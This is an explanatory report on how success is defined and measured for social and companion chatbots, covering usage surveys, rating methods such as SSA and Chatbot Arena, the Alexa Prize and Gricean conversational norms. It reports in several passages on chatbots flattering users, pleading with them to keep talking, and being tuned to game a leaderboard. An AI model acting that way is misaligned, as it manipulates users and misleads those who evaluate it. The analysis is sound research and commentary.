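# Defining and measuring success for social and companion chatbots

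## What social chatbots are and why they are hard to judge

An automated booking system succeeds when the customer gets the right table on the right evening, and the restaurant can check that within hours. When someone talks to a chatbot for company, nothing in the transcript marks a comparable point at which the task is complete. The conversations also vary in length and in how users feel afterwards. Developers, researchers, users and lawmakers have proposed different standards for judging such systems, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

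A social chatbot is a conversational system that people use for company, emotional support or conversation itself, and not only to complete a task. A companion chatbot is a social chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user, or one that a user has come to treat that way. Replika and Character.AI are well-known products built for this purpose. Replika's users choose their character's name, appearance and role, such as friend or romantic partner.

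The second half of the definition includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), the report of a workshop that Stanford researchers organised with Anthropic (the maker of Claude), calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with either Replika or ChatGPT, and interviewed 30. Most use matched how the products are marketed, but some people had Replika help with their writing and others confided in ChatGPT. Because the researchers recruited partly from online fan groups for each product, the study shows that some people mix the two uses, but not how many.

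### How many people use chatbots for company

Larger surveys give a better idea of the numbers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, before enrolling them in a trial. Over the previous year a third of them (33%) had turned to AI for company, for social contact or for help with their feelings, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI accounted for most of this: 68% had used it, against 5% for products designed for companionship. (The paper does not state the base of these two percentages, but the 68% must refer to people who had sought company from AI, since it exceeds the 33% who had.)

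American figures are lower. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the same survey of 5,119 people, found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and at most about one in ten use Character.AI. Small shares can still mean many people. English-language companion apps have more than 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide, according to the Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025).

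AI companions are common among young people, including those with friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes the main results of a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in various countries. In the survey, 33% said they had an AI companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least about a quarter of the sample had both.

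### From ELIZA to the Alexa Prize

People were confiding in chatbots long before any of these products existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's typed sentences and rephrasing them as questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask why she was unhappy. The program did not understand what unhappiness is, yet some users believed it understood them. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. It makes it hard to judge a social chatbot by asking its users, because their feeling of being understood is poor evidence about the program, even though the feeling is real and may do them good.

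The best-known test of a conversational machine dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing offered the test as a workable substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and it is a poor standard for companionship. The judge is trying to expose the machine, which is not how people usually talk to a companion. A machine may also have to hide its strengths to pass, for instance by pausing over arithmetic. And seeming human does not make a machine good company, since many people are dull to talk to.

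Amazon's researchers faced this choice of standard when they set up the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest announced in 2016. Sixteen university teams built "socialbots" meant to talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes with owners of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Voice assistants at the time mostly handled short tasks such as playing music. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conversational AI* that the organisers decided against the Turing test because users knew they were talking to a machine, and the organisers wanted them to have the best conversation they could, without guessing games or trick questions. Users rated each conversation afterwards.

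The organisers used "best" to mean coherent, relevant, interesting and able to keep users engaged as long as possible. Coherence and relevance are properties of the replies, interest is the user's reaction, and the length of a conversation is something a server can log. A conversation can be long because the user is absorbed, or because the speech recognition keeps failing and she has to repeat herself.

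### Targets and the measures that stand in for them

The target is what a developer wants to achieve, and the proxy is what the developer measures instead. For the booking system, the two are nearly the same. A confirmed booking occasionally has the wrong date, but the diner soon complains. For a companion chatbot, the target might be that a lonely user becomes less lonely, and the proxy might be the thumbs-up she gives at the end of a chat. The thumbs-up is easy to collect, but it records that she liked the chat, which may have little to do with whether she is less lonely three months later.

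Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after, and a survey measure can easily lack it. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which is amusement or entertainment. Of the people who qualified, 66% had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The 27% figure measures personal and recreational use of AI, so "companion" is a misleading word for it.

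Ratings of chatbots have the same problem. Suppose a developer asks raters to score replies for empathy, and the raters give high marks to any reply that opens with a sympathetic phrase. The score then measures whether a reply opens with such a phrase, so a chatbot could score well while ignoring everything the user wrote.

A measure that works well at first may also stop working once people begin to aim at it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a company finds that users who enjoy their conversations stay longer, so it begins to choose between versions of its chatbot by minutes per session. A version that ends every reply with a question, or answers each goodbye with a plea to stay, will now beat one that lets a conversation end. Minutes go up, but they no longer indicate enjoyment,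 because the company has found other ways to increase them.

In Elon University's sample, 27% of users said that their chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a document on AI chatbots for Virginia's legislature, lists prolonging conversations and providing weak ways to disengage among the design features it associates with emotional and relational risks, but it finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) names misaligned optimisation objectives, meaning training goals that diverge from the user's interests, as a possible cause of harm, and presents this as a hypothesis to test.

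### How a proxy gets into the training

Goodhart's law applies to chatbots because developers use proxies to train them as well as to assess them. Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. A language model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will pick. It gives each reply a score, r. In the common formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies score higher. A reward model can also learn from other signals, such as whether the user sends another message.

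The chatbot will learn to produce whatever the people choosing between replies liked. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can help a reply win such a comparison. In Elon University's survey, 35% of respondents said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Kirk and colleagues also note that developers typically collect preferences in brief, isolated interactions, while users may talk to the finished system for months. A preference expressed after one reply cannot reflect effects that take weeks to appear.

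### Replies, reactions and what happens afterwards

When a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother, an evaluator can study the chatbot's replies, the man's reactions during the conversation, or what changes in his life afterwards.

The replies are the easiest to study. A human rater can check from the transcript whether the chatbot kept the facts of the quarrel straight or claimed to have brothers of its own. A model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria, can do the same, and this makes very large comparisons practical. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the answers of 100 models to 100 test prompts for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning how far the replies presented the chatbot as a personality and invited a personal bond.

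His reactions during use include what he does and what he reports. Engagement is how much he uses the chatbot, measured in turns, minutes, messages or return visits. Engagingness is his own rating of how enjoyable or absorbing the conversation was. The two can differ, just as someone can spend an hour scrolling through a feed without enjoying it. An evaluator might also ask about his mood before and after the chat.

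What happens after the conversation is the hardest to observe. He might ring his brother, or he might never do so because talking about the quarrel was relief enough. Researchers usually study this level with questionnaires, repeated after weeks or months. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues used standard scales of loneliness, social connection, depression and anxiety, and general wellbeing, alongside ratings after every conversation.

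Good results at one of these levels do not guarantee good results at the next. The man may be unmoved by an excellent reply, and a conversation that cheers him up may do nothing to resolve the quarrel. Most people would probably say that his life matters more than his rating, but his life also depends on his job, his health and his brother, so the chatbot's effect on it is hard to isolate. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots. Heavy users would then be lonelier than average even if the chatbots were helping them.

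A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the condition. The result applies only to the conditions compared in the trial. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to warmer or cooler versions of one model, which isolates the effect of warmth but doesn't test whether either version is better than an evening with a friend.

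### Who does the judging

Users have the most direct knowledge of how a conversation felt, and they are mostly positive. In Elon University's sample, 77% said that they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 16% said that they feel worse. The wider public is more pessimistic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports Pew's survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said that they do more to help. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30 expect harm, even though they are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, so unfamiliarity with the technology does not obviously explain the pessimism. The two surveys can both be right, because Elon asked a broad group of users about their own feelings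 after a chat, while Pew asked the public what chatbots do to lonely people.

Other judges see different evidence. An outside rater can apply the same criteria to many systems but sees only the text. A company can observe millions of conversations and test one version against another, though it may also earn more when people talk more. Linthicum's report recommends closer partnerships between developers and academics because developers hold the real-world data and academics offer an independence that industry-only studies often lack. A clinician knows what worsening depression looks like but mainly meets people who are already in trouble. A public authority has to write one rule for adults and children, whether they are content or desperate.

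Some of their disagreements are about values, and better data would not settle them. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion chatbot should be allowed to foster and when protecting adult users becomes paternalistic.

The standards in use reflect these different positions. Human raters judge the quality of the conversation. Linguists and philosophers have described norms for good conversation, such as cooperation, truthfulness and fit with the context, and other researchers study politeness and warmth. Companies have long relied on engagement. Psychologists and a growing number of developers focus on the user's wellbeing, which they measure in people or try to predict from tests of the chatbot's behaviour. Companies and lawmakers have also written rules of conduct for chatbots, with particular attention to children and users in crisis.

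## Conversation quality as judged by human raters

Researchers usually judge how well a chatbot converses by having people talk to it, or read its conversations, and rate it. They developed most of the methods between about 2016 and 2023, when chatbots often lost track of the conversation or repeated themselves. Current models rarely do either, so the scores from those years are out of date. Researchers still use the methods, which have the same weaknesses as before.

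### Ways of asking a rater

On a rating scale, raters answer a question such as "How interesting was the conversation?" with a number, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, they judge two chatbots side by side and pick the better one. They can do either after every reply or once at the end of the conversation, which makes four basic methods. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) also describes a variant in which chatbots talk only to each other and people compare the transcripts. This saves the cost of human partners, but the chatbots don't behave like users.

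*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared these methods and found that each worked in some cases and failed in others. Pairwise choices pick up subtle differences and avoid some of the problems with absolute scores, which can shift from one round of rating to the next. Ratings of each reply show how a chatbot's performance changes during a conversation, while ratings of the whole conversation better show whether it was coherent.

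### Why automatic scores failed

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers looked for scores a computer could calculate. They borrowed several from machine translation, including BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a system's output shares with a reference text written by a person. For a chatbot, the reference is the reply a person gave at that point in a recorded conversation.

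Word-overlap scores such as BLEU rate a chatbot's reply by how closely its wording matches a recorded reply, so they can penalise good replies and reward nonsense. Suppose a user writes that she has just got back from Lisbon, and the recorded reply is "Lucky you, how was the weather?" The reply "I've always wanted to go there. What did you see?" shares almost no words with it and scores close to zero, while "Lucky you, how was the whale?" scores well. A translator has to convey the meaning of a given sentence, which limits the choice of words, but a remark in conversation has a vast number of acceptable replies. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists the failure to allow for this among the drawbacks of word-overlap scores, and reports that they correlate only very weakly with human judgements of dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue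 System* (2016) reports that BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgement even with several reference replies, and that a modified version using human ratings of those replies reached only a weak to moderate correlation.

Perplexity is a different kind of automatic score that measures how well a model predicts what people say next. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first word a person actually wrote, p₂ to the second, and so on up to the Nth, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that gave every actual word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

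### Meena and the two-question score

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) reported better results with perplexity, but they first needed a human score to check it against. They were testing Meena, a chatbot they had trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. They asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says she loves tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific.

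The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages:

SSA = (% of replies that are sensible + % of replies that are specific) / 2

If a chatbot gives 20 replies, of which 16 make sense and 9 are also specific, it scores 80% for sensibleness and 45% for specificity, so its Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is 62.5%.

The second question lowers the scores of evasive chatbots. To show this, the researchers built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. But none of its replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

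In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, Meena scored 79% and people talking to each other scored 86%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%. The human score averages 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity, which is lower because people sometimes run out of ideas or lose interest. The human score is therefore not an upper limit, and a chatbot could exceed it by making a specific remark about everything, yet still be tiring to talk to.

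Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA across versions of Meena, so perplexity is useful to a team improving one model on one set of data. But it does not capture everything that raters notice. Adiwardana and colleagues raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 79% by changing how it chose among possible replies and by filtering out repetitions, which left the underlying model, and therefore its perplexity, unchanged.

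SSA also leaves out a good deal, including humour and empathy, which Adiwardana and colleagues name among the qualities a fuller measure might include. They tried other questions in pilot studies but settled on two, partly because raters agreed less on more subjective ones. This makes the score more reliable, but strangers disagree about some of the qualities people value in company. On the two chosen questions, raters agreed on 76% of judgements about sense and 66% about specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity.

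Their result for XiaoIce, a Chinese social chatbot that Microsoft designed for long-term company, suggests how much this can matter. XiaoIce had the lowest SSA, at only 31%, but SSA does not measure companionship, and the volunteers who talked to it reported that it showed empathy and personality. The comparison was not quite fair, since most volunteers shared one account, which made the chatbot's user profile unreliable, and they may have been talking to a reduced version.

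### Eight questions instead of two

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), published a year before Meena, asked raters about many more qualities. It built on ConvAI2, a 2018 competition whose only question about quality was how much crowd workers had enjoyed talking to each chatbot. See and colleagues kept that question as their measure of engagingness and added seven. These asked whether the conversation was interesting, whether the chatbot listened, how much it asked about the rater, whether it repeated itself, whether its English was natural, whether it made sense, and whether it seemed to be a person or a bot. They tested 28 settings of a model, and over 100 crowd workers judged each setting after a six-turn conversation. Other crowd workers chatted with each other for comparison. Everyone had a brief description of an invented character to play and instructions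 to get to know their partner.

To control question-asking, the researchers trained the model on examples labelled with eleven target rates, from no questions to a question in every reply, and then chose a rate for each test. To control repetition, they changed how the model scored each possible next word. A model normally favours the word w with the highest log-probability, log P(w). They changed the score to log P(w) + weight × feature(w), where the feature might be 1 if the word would repeat a two-word phrase the chatbot had already used, and 0 otherwise. A negative weight discourages repetition.

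Repetition was the worst fault. In the uncontrolled model's replies, 47% of two-word phrases had already appeared in its earlier replies, against 5% in human conversation. Reducing repetition raised the engagingness rating from 2.35 to 2.89 on a scale of 1 to 4. Someone who judged replies one at a time would have missed the problem. The automatic scores did not reflect it either, and would have placed the uncontrolled model fourth out of 26 entries in ConvAI2.

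The best rate of question-asking depended on what raters were judging. They enjoyed the conversation most when 65.7% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, but they rated it the best listener at 48.9%. People in the original human conversations asked questions in 28.8% of their turns. When the chatbot asked a question in nearly every reply, raters enjoyed the conversation less, but only 11.9% said it asked too many, so people can evidently be put off by something they don't report when asked.

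The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Individual enjoyment ratings typically differed from the average by about 0.9 points, so with little more than 100 raters per setting, each average is uncertain by almost 0.1. The 65.7% setting scored only 0.19 higher than the 48.9% setting on enjoyment, and it scored 0.14 lower on listening. See and colleagues adjusted their main results for strict and lenient raters, which helps, but a repeat of the study could well find different optimal rates.

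The chatbot fell much further short of people on seeming human than on enjoyment. Its most engaging setting scored 3.07 for enjoyment, not far below the 3.31 that people gave each other, but it scored 2.42 for seeming human, compared with 3.40 for people. A chatbot can therefore be nearly as enjoyable to talk to as a stranger even when most people can tell it is a chatbot. This is further evidence against using the Turing test as a standard for companion chatbots.

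Improving one quality could also harm another. When the researchers pushed the model towards rarer words, raters found that it was more engaging and listened better, but was less fluent and made less sense. A single overall score combines these qualities and gives each a weight, even if the developer hasn't thought about what the weights should be.

The way raters were asked also affected the results. On the rating scale, the versions with rarer words were rated about as interesting as the version that only avoided repetition. See and colleagues then showed raters pairs of the same conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. Raters chose the three versions with rarer words in 84%, 76% and 56% of the comparisons. The researchers suspect that raters using the scale were judging the task, which was only moderately interesting regardless of the partner.

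### The Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize is a useful check on laboratory results because people who tried its socialbots could stop whenever they liked, whereas crowd workers are paid to keep talking.

To meet the goal of the Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge, as Amazon described it in 2023, a socialbot had to earn at least 4.0 out of 5 from a panel of judges, who also had to find at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final coherent and engaging for at least 20 minutes. No team managed this in five contests between 2017 and 2023. The 2018 winner, from the University of California, Davis, scored 3.1 with conversations averaging just under ten minutes, Amazon announced. Emory University came closest in 2020 with 3.81, according to *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. The 2021 winner, from Czech Technical University, had longer conversations, at 14 minutes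 and 14 seconds, but Amazon gives its rating as 3.28.

Ordinary users' ratings rose in the early years of the Alexa Prize. The average across all teams in the semifinals was 2.87 in 2017, according to Ram and colleagues. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports averages of 3.19 in 2018 and 3.47 in 2020.

Most conversations nevertheless stayed short. In 2017 the three finalists had an average rating of 3.45, and half of their conversations lasted less than 1 minute 53 seconds. Stanford's socialbot, Chirpy Cardinal, did slightly better in the 2020 contest. *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, by Paranjape, See and colleagues, reports an average rating of 3.6 and a median conversation of 2 minutes 16 seconds, although the longest tenth ran for more than 12 minutes. Conversations were longer in the 2021 final, where VentureBeat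 reported that all three finalists achieved 20-minute conversations in front of the judges and the average was 12 minutes 42 seconds. People taking part in a final have a reason to keep talking that users at home do not.

A two-minute chat can still earn a decent rating. Many people were probably trying out a novelty and may have thought two pleasant minutes deserved a 4. Rating was also optional, so people who left annoyed may be missing from the average. Finally, Amazon asked users to rate their chats by answering "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and someone might welcome another chat next week without having wanted this one to last longer.

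In 2023 several teams built their socialbots around large language models, which could discuss a wider range of topics than earlier systems, but ratings fell. In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) attribute the drop to users' expectations, which public chatbots such as ChatGPT had raised. The larger models also took longer to answer, which may have contributed because users cared about delay. Amazon had seen a similar drop in 2021, when it had users rate the previous year's winner again and the rating was about 10% lower, though by then the bot's knowledge of current events was out of date. If expectations do rise in this way, a rating of 3.5 in 2023 does not represent the same performance as a 3.5 in 2020.

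### How far raters agree

In Amazon's data, different groups of raters agreed closely on how socialbots ranked but much less on the quality of individual conversations. In 2017, both the public and more than a thousand Amazon employees rated the socialbots. Ram and colleagues found that the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average, but the two groups ranked the 15 socialbots in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. In 2021, Amazon had outside annotators score 930 individual conversations that users had already rated, and the correlation was only 0.21. A third of the users had given 5 out of 5, while the annotators gave that score to 3% of the conversations.

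The results are compatible. Averages over thousands of conversations cancel out most differences of taste and mood, so they can reliably show which socialbot people generally prefer. They reveal little about whether a particular person enjoyed a particular conversation. This makes them suitable for ranking socialbots in a contest, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether she would enjoy talking to a particular companion.

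Experts can also differ from the public. See and colleagues examined 100 examples and concluded that one setting made their model less likely to ignore the user, but crowd workers rated the model a slightly worse listener with that setting. The researchers guess that the crowd workers were more bothered than they were by slightly odd replies, and less bothered by bland, unrelated ones.

Rating criteria can themselves cause ratings to differ from what users like. Gabriel and colleagues describe a five-point scale for single replies that reserved the top mark for replies that were hard to identify as a bot's. An accurate, complete reply that obviously came from a machine could get at most a 4. Ratings of enjoyment and of seeming human differed widely in See and colleagues' study, so such a scale will undervalue some replies that users like.

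One way to reduce the noise is to compare each user's ratings only with that user's other ratings, so that it doesn't matter whether one user's 3 means the same as another's. Johnston and colleagues took users who had rated both of two socialbots and counted how many rated the first one higher. If there were no real difference between the socialbots, each user with a preference would be equally likely to favour either one. For example, if 200 users had a preference, a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would then occur less than 1% of the time.

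### Public leaderboards

When nearly every reply makes sense, raters can still distinguish between models by choosing which of two replies they prefer. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking, is based on these pairwise preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023. A visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. The expected share of votes for model A over model B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)), where R is a model's score, so a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes.

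Visitors choose their own topics, so their votes cover a wider range of conversations than any fixed test. But most of them vote after only a turn or two, and presentation can sway them. When the site's operators adjusted the ranking in 2024 for the length and formatting of replies, several models changed places. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower, which is another example of Goodhart's law, with votes as the proxy.

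A leaderboard also hides disagreement among voters. If 60% prefer brisk replies and 40% prefer gentle ones, the brisk model leads by about 70 rating points, however much the minority dislikes it. That may be acceptable for a general ranking, but the 40% would be better served by the lower-ranked model when choosing a companion.

### What a short chat can say about a long relationship

The raters in these studies talked with each chatbot for a few minutes, and many were paid to do so. Someone with a companion chatbot may talk to it every evening for a year. A short test can still rule out some chatbots, since one that contradicts itself within six turns is unlikely to be good company after months of use.

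Other faults take longer to appear. See and colleagues could detect repetition within a six-turn conversation, but their test would miss a chatbot that told the same anecdote once in each conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that even conversations of 14 to 28 turns may be too short to reach deeper topics or test long-term memory, and may give too much weight to greetings and goodbyes.

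Some qualities that raters like may become faults in real use. The question rate that raters enjoyed most came from a task in which strangers had to get to know each other, and See and colleagues caution that people may tolerate constant questions less in real life. A companion that still asked as many questions after three months would seem to have forgotten the user's earlier answers.

Ratings from regular users come closer to what a developer of companion chatbots needs to know. Amazon used frequent users' ratings as one of its measures in 2017, reasoning that these people had settled expectations and could compare socialbots. However, people who dislike a chatbot tend to leave, so its average rating can rise even if nobody likes it more than before. Recruiting people in advance, as Kirk and colleagues did for their month-long trial, reduces this problem. Even then, conversation ratings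 don't measure how the rest of a user's life is going.

An outside rater who read a man's conversation about his brother could judge the chatbot's replies, but she would not know that this was the tenth evening he had told the story, or that he had not answered his brother's call that afternoon.

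## Norms of conversation: cooperation, truth and context

A rater can like a reply that the chatbot should not have given. Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she can't sleep the night before a job interview and asks what to do. "You'll definitely get the job" might please her and earn a high rating, but the chatbot has no basis for saying so. To explain what is wrong with the reply, we need a standard for what a conversation partner ought to say. Philosophers of language have been working on such standards since the 1960s.

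### Grice's four maxims

The best-known standard comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argues that people in a conversation normally share some purpose, or at least a direction, and expect each other to contribute what it requires at each point. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims. The chatbot talking to the sleepless woman could break any of them:

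- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires and no more. A 900-word guide to sleep would break this maxim, and so would "Try to relax."
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. "You'll definitely get the job" breaks this one.
- Relation: be relevant. The chatbot would break this maxim by asking what she plans to watch at the weekend.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Attenuation of pre-sleep cognitive arousal may be indicated" is relevant and possibly true, but few people would understand it at midnight.

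The maxims can conflict. If she asks what the interviewers will want to know, a fully informative answer requires guesses, so the chatbot has to say less or admit that it is guessing. The maxims also differ in importance. Grice thought that a long-winded speaker deserved milder criticism than one who said something he believed to be false.

Speakers also rely on the maxims to communicate things they don't say. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver will assume that the garage may be open, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. A man whose friend has just betrayed him might say "He's a fine friend", and listeners who know the story will understand that he means the opposite. Grice called openly breaking a maxim in this way flouting it, and distinguished this from quietly violating one, which is liable to mislead.

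Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information efficiently, and he admitted that this was too narrow. He suggested that in casual talk, such as a chat over a garden wall, the common aim is for each person to take on the other's passing interests for the time being. This describes companion talk rather well. If the sleepless woman wants company until she feels calmer, a few sentences about her worries would be more cooperative than excellent advice about sleep.

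Users seem to apply the maxims to machines. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) examined people's exchanges with Alexa and found that they judged its replies by all four maxims, especially relevance. They objected when Alexa gave too little information but not when it gave too much, and they rarely complained that it had said something false. The researchers interpret this last result as a sign of trust, but the result is weak evidence that Alexa was accurate, since users who believed a false answer would have had no reason to complain.

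Language models, by contrast, tend to breach the maxim of quantity by saying too much. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) notes that they produce wordy replies that give an impression of expertise, and attributes this to training that over-optimizes an imperfect reward model, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

### Different purposes, different norms

If a good contribution is one that serves the purpose of the conversation, the standard has to change with the purpose. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) develops this argument for chatbots. It begins with three ways of assessing an utterance. Syntax concerns whether a sentence is grammatical, and semantics concerns its literal meaning. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but its literal meaning makes no sense. Pragmatics concerns what an utterance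 means in its context. If a chatbot tells someone upset by the news to do whatever makes him feel better, the literal meaning includes bullying his colleagues. He knows the chatbot isn't suggesting this only because he understands the context.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a standard division of utterances into five kinds, each with its own test. An assertive, such as "It's raining", should be true. A directive, such as advice to see a therapist, should serve a goal the listener has reason to pursue. A commissive, such as a promise, is valid if the speaker keeps it. A performative, such as a declaration of war, works only if the speaker has the authority to make it. An expressive, such as "I'm so angry right now", conveys the speaker's state of mind and so presupposes that the speaker has one.

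No single test of truth covers all five kinds of speech act, and chatbots are poorly suited to performing some of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of expressives (statements of feeling) from chatbots, and of promises from systems that lack memory or any means of acting. Companion chatbots routinely use both. Only the company can keep a promise like "I'll always be here for you", and it may close the product.

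They give three examples of how a conversation's purpose shapes its norms. In scientific talk, people try to explain, predict or control things, so they need evidence and a clear line between fact and opinion. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, three days after its 2022 launch because it produced false and offensive text. The purpose of public political debate is to let people who disagree live and work together, so civility matters more. In storytelling, the goal is originality, so a chatbot may invent facts and express feelings as part of a role. Even this freedom has limits, which the game AI Dungeon exceeded when it sometimes generated sexual stories involving children.

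Companionship is not one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three domains, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of them. In one evening a user might ask her companion about a rash, argue with it about an election and continue a story about pirates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such mixtures and call their domains simplifications. A harder problem for their approach is who decides the purpose of a conversation. The user may want company while the developer wants her to renew her subscription, and a norm based on a shared purpose doesn't help when the purposes differ. They suggest that public discussion should help settle which ideals apply, which is reasonable but leaves developers without an answer for now.

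### Keeping track of context

A chatbot can follow these norms only if it can tell what kind of conversation it is in. *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) examines whether chatbots handle context as people do. Its central idea is common ground, the information that everyone in a conversation takes for granted and assumes the others do too. Each remark that the listener accepts adds to it. If a man has been discussing his brother and says "He rang", the chatbot can use the common ground to work out that "he" is the brother. If they had both assumed that the brother lied, and the man now learns that he didn't, the chatbot has to drop that assumption and anything that depended on it.

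Sterken and Kirkpatrick also use the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a conversation has something like the scoreboard in a baseball game. It records what has happened so far, including questions asked and promises made, and this determines what it makes sense to say next. From these ideas they derive eleven requirements. For example, a chatbot should understand what users imply, repair misunderstandings, keep different conversations separate and let users ask what it is assuming about them. It should also remember earlier conversations as far as privacy allows, which is especially important for a companion.

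They doubt that present designs can meet all eleven. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and in a long conversation the earliest messages drop out. Developers can summarise old messages, enlarge the window, or store facts separately and retrieve them. But summaries lose detail, larger windows cost more, and retrieval sometimes returns the wrong facts.

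Remembering more can also cause problems. Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe a user who discusses philosophy with a companion and later turns to her holiday, but the chatbot keeps inserting philosophical ideas into the travel talk. They conclude that a chatbot that remembers too little becomes incoherent, while one that remembers too much mixes separate parts of the user's life. This is a real difficulty for engineers, but it doesn't look like a limit in principle. A friend with an excellent memory would remember the philosophy and still know not to bring it up when talking about the holiday. The chatbot needs better judgement about when to use what it has stored. Sterken and Kirkpatrick are inclined to think the limitations are insurmountable, but allow that they might not be.

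Their other main complaint is that training gives chatbots a fixed personality. A professor can joke at a conference dinner and be formal in a lecture, but they argue that a chatbot has the same corporate manner everywhere, and that users can't make it sarcastic without bypassing its safeguards. This overstates how rigid chatbots are. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman called Ayrin who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and told it to be dominant and protective but sweet. Developers do keep some rules fixed whatever the user asks for, which can be an advantage in a companion. A user in distress may be better off if she can't get it to agree that nobody else cares about her.

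### "I missed you"

Suppose a user opens her companion app after a week away and the chatbot says, "I missed you." Taken literally, this means that the chatbot felt her absence during the week. But in the usual design, the model computes nothing about her between conversations, so there is no reason to think it missed her, whatever one believes about machine consciousness.

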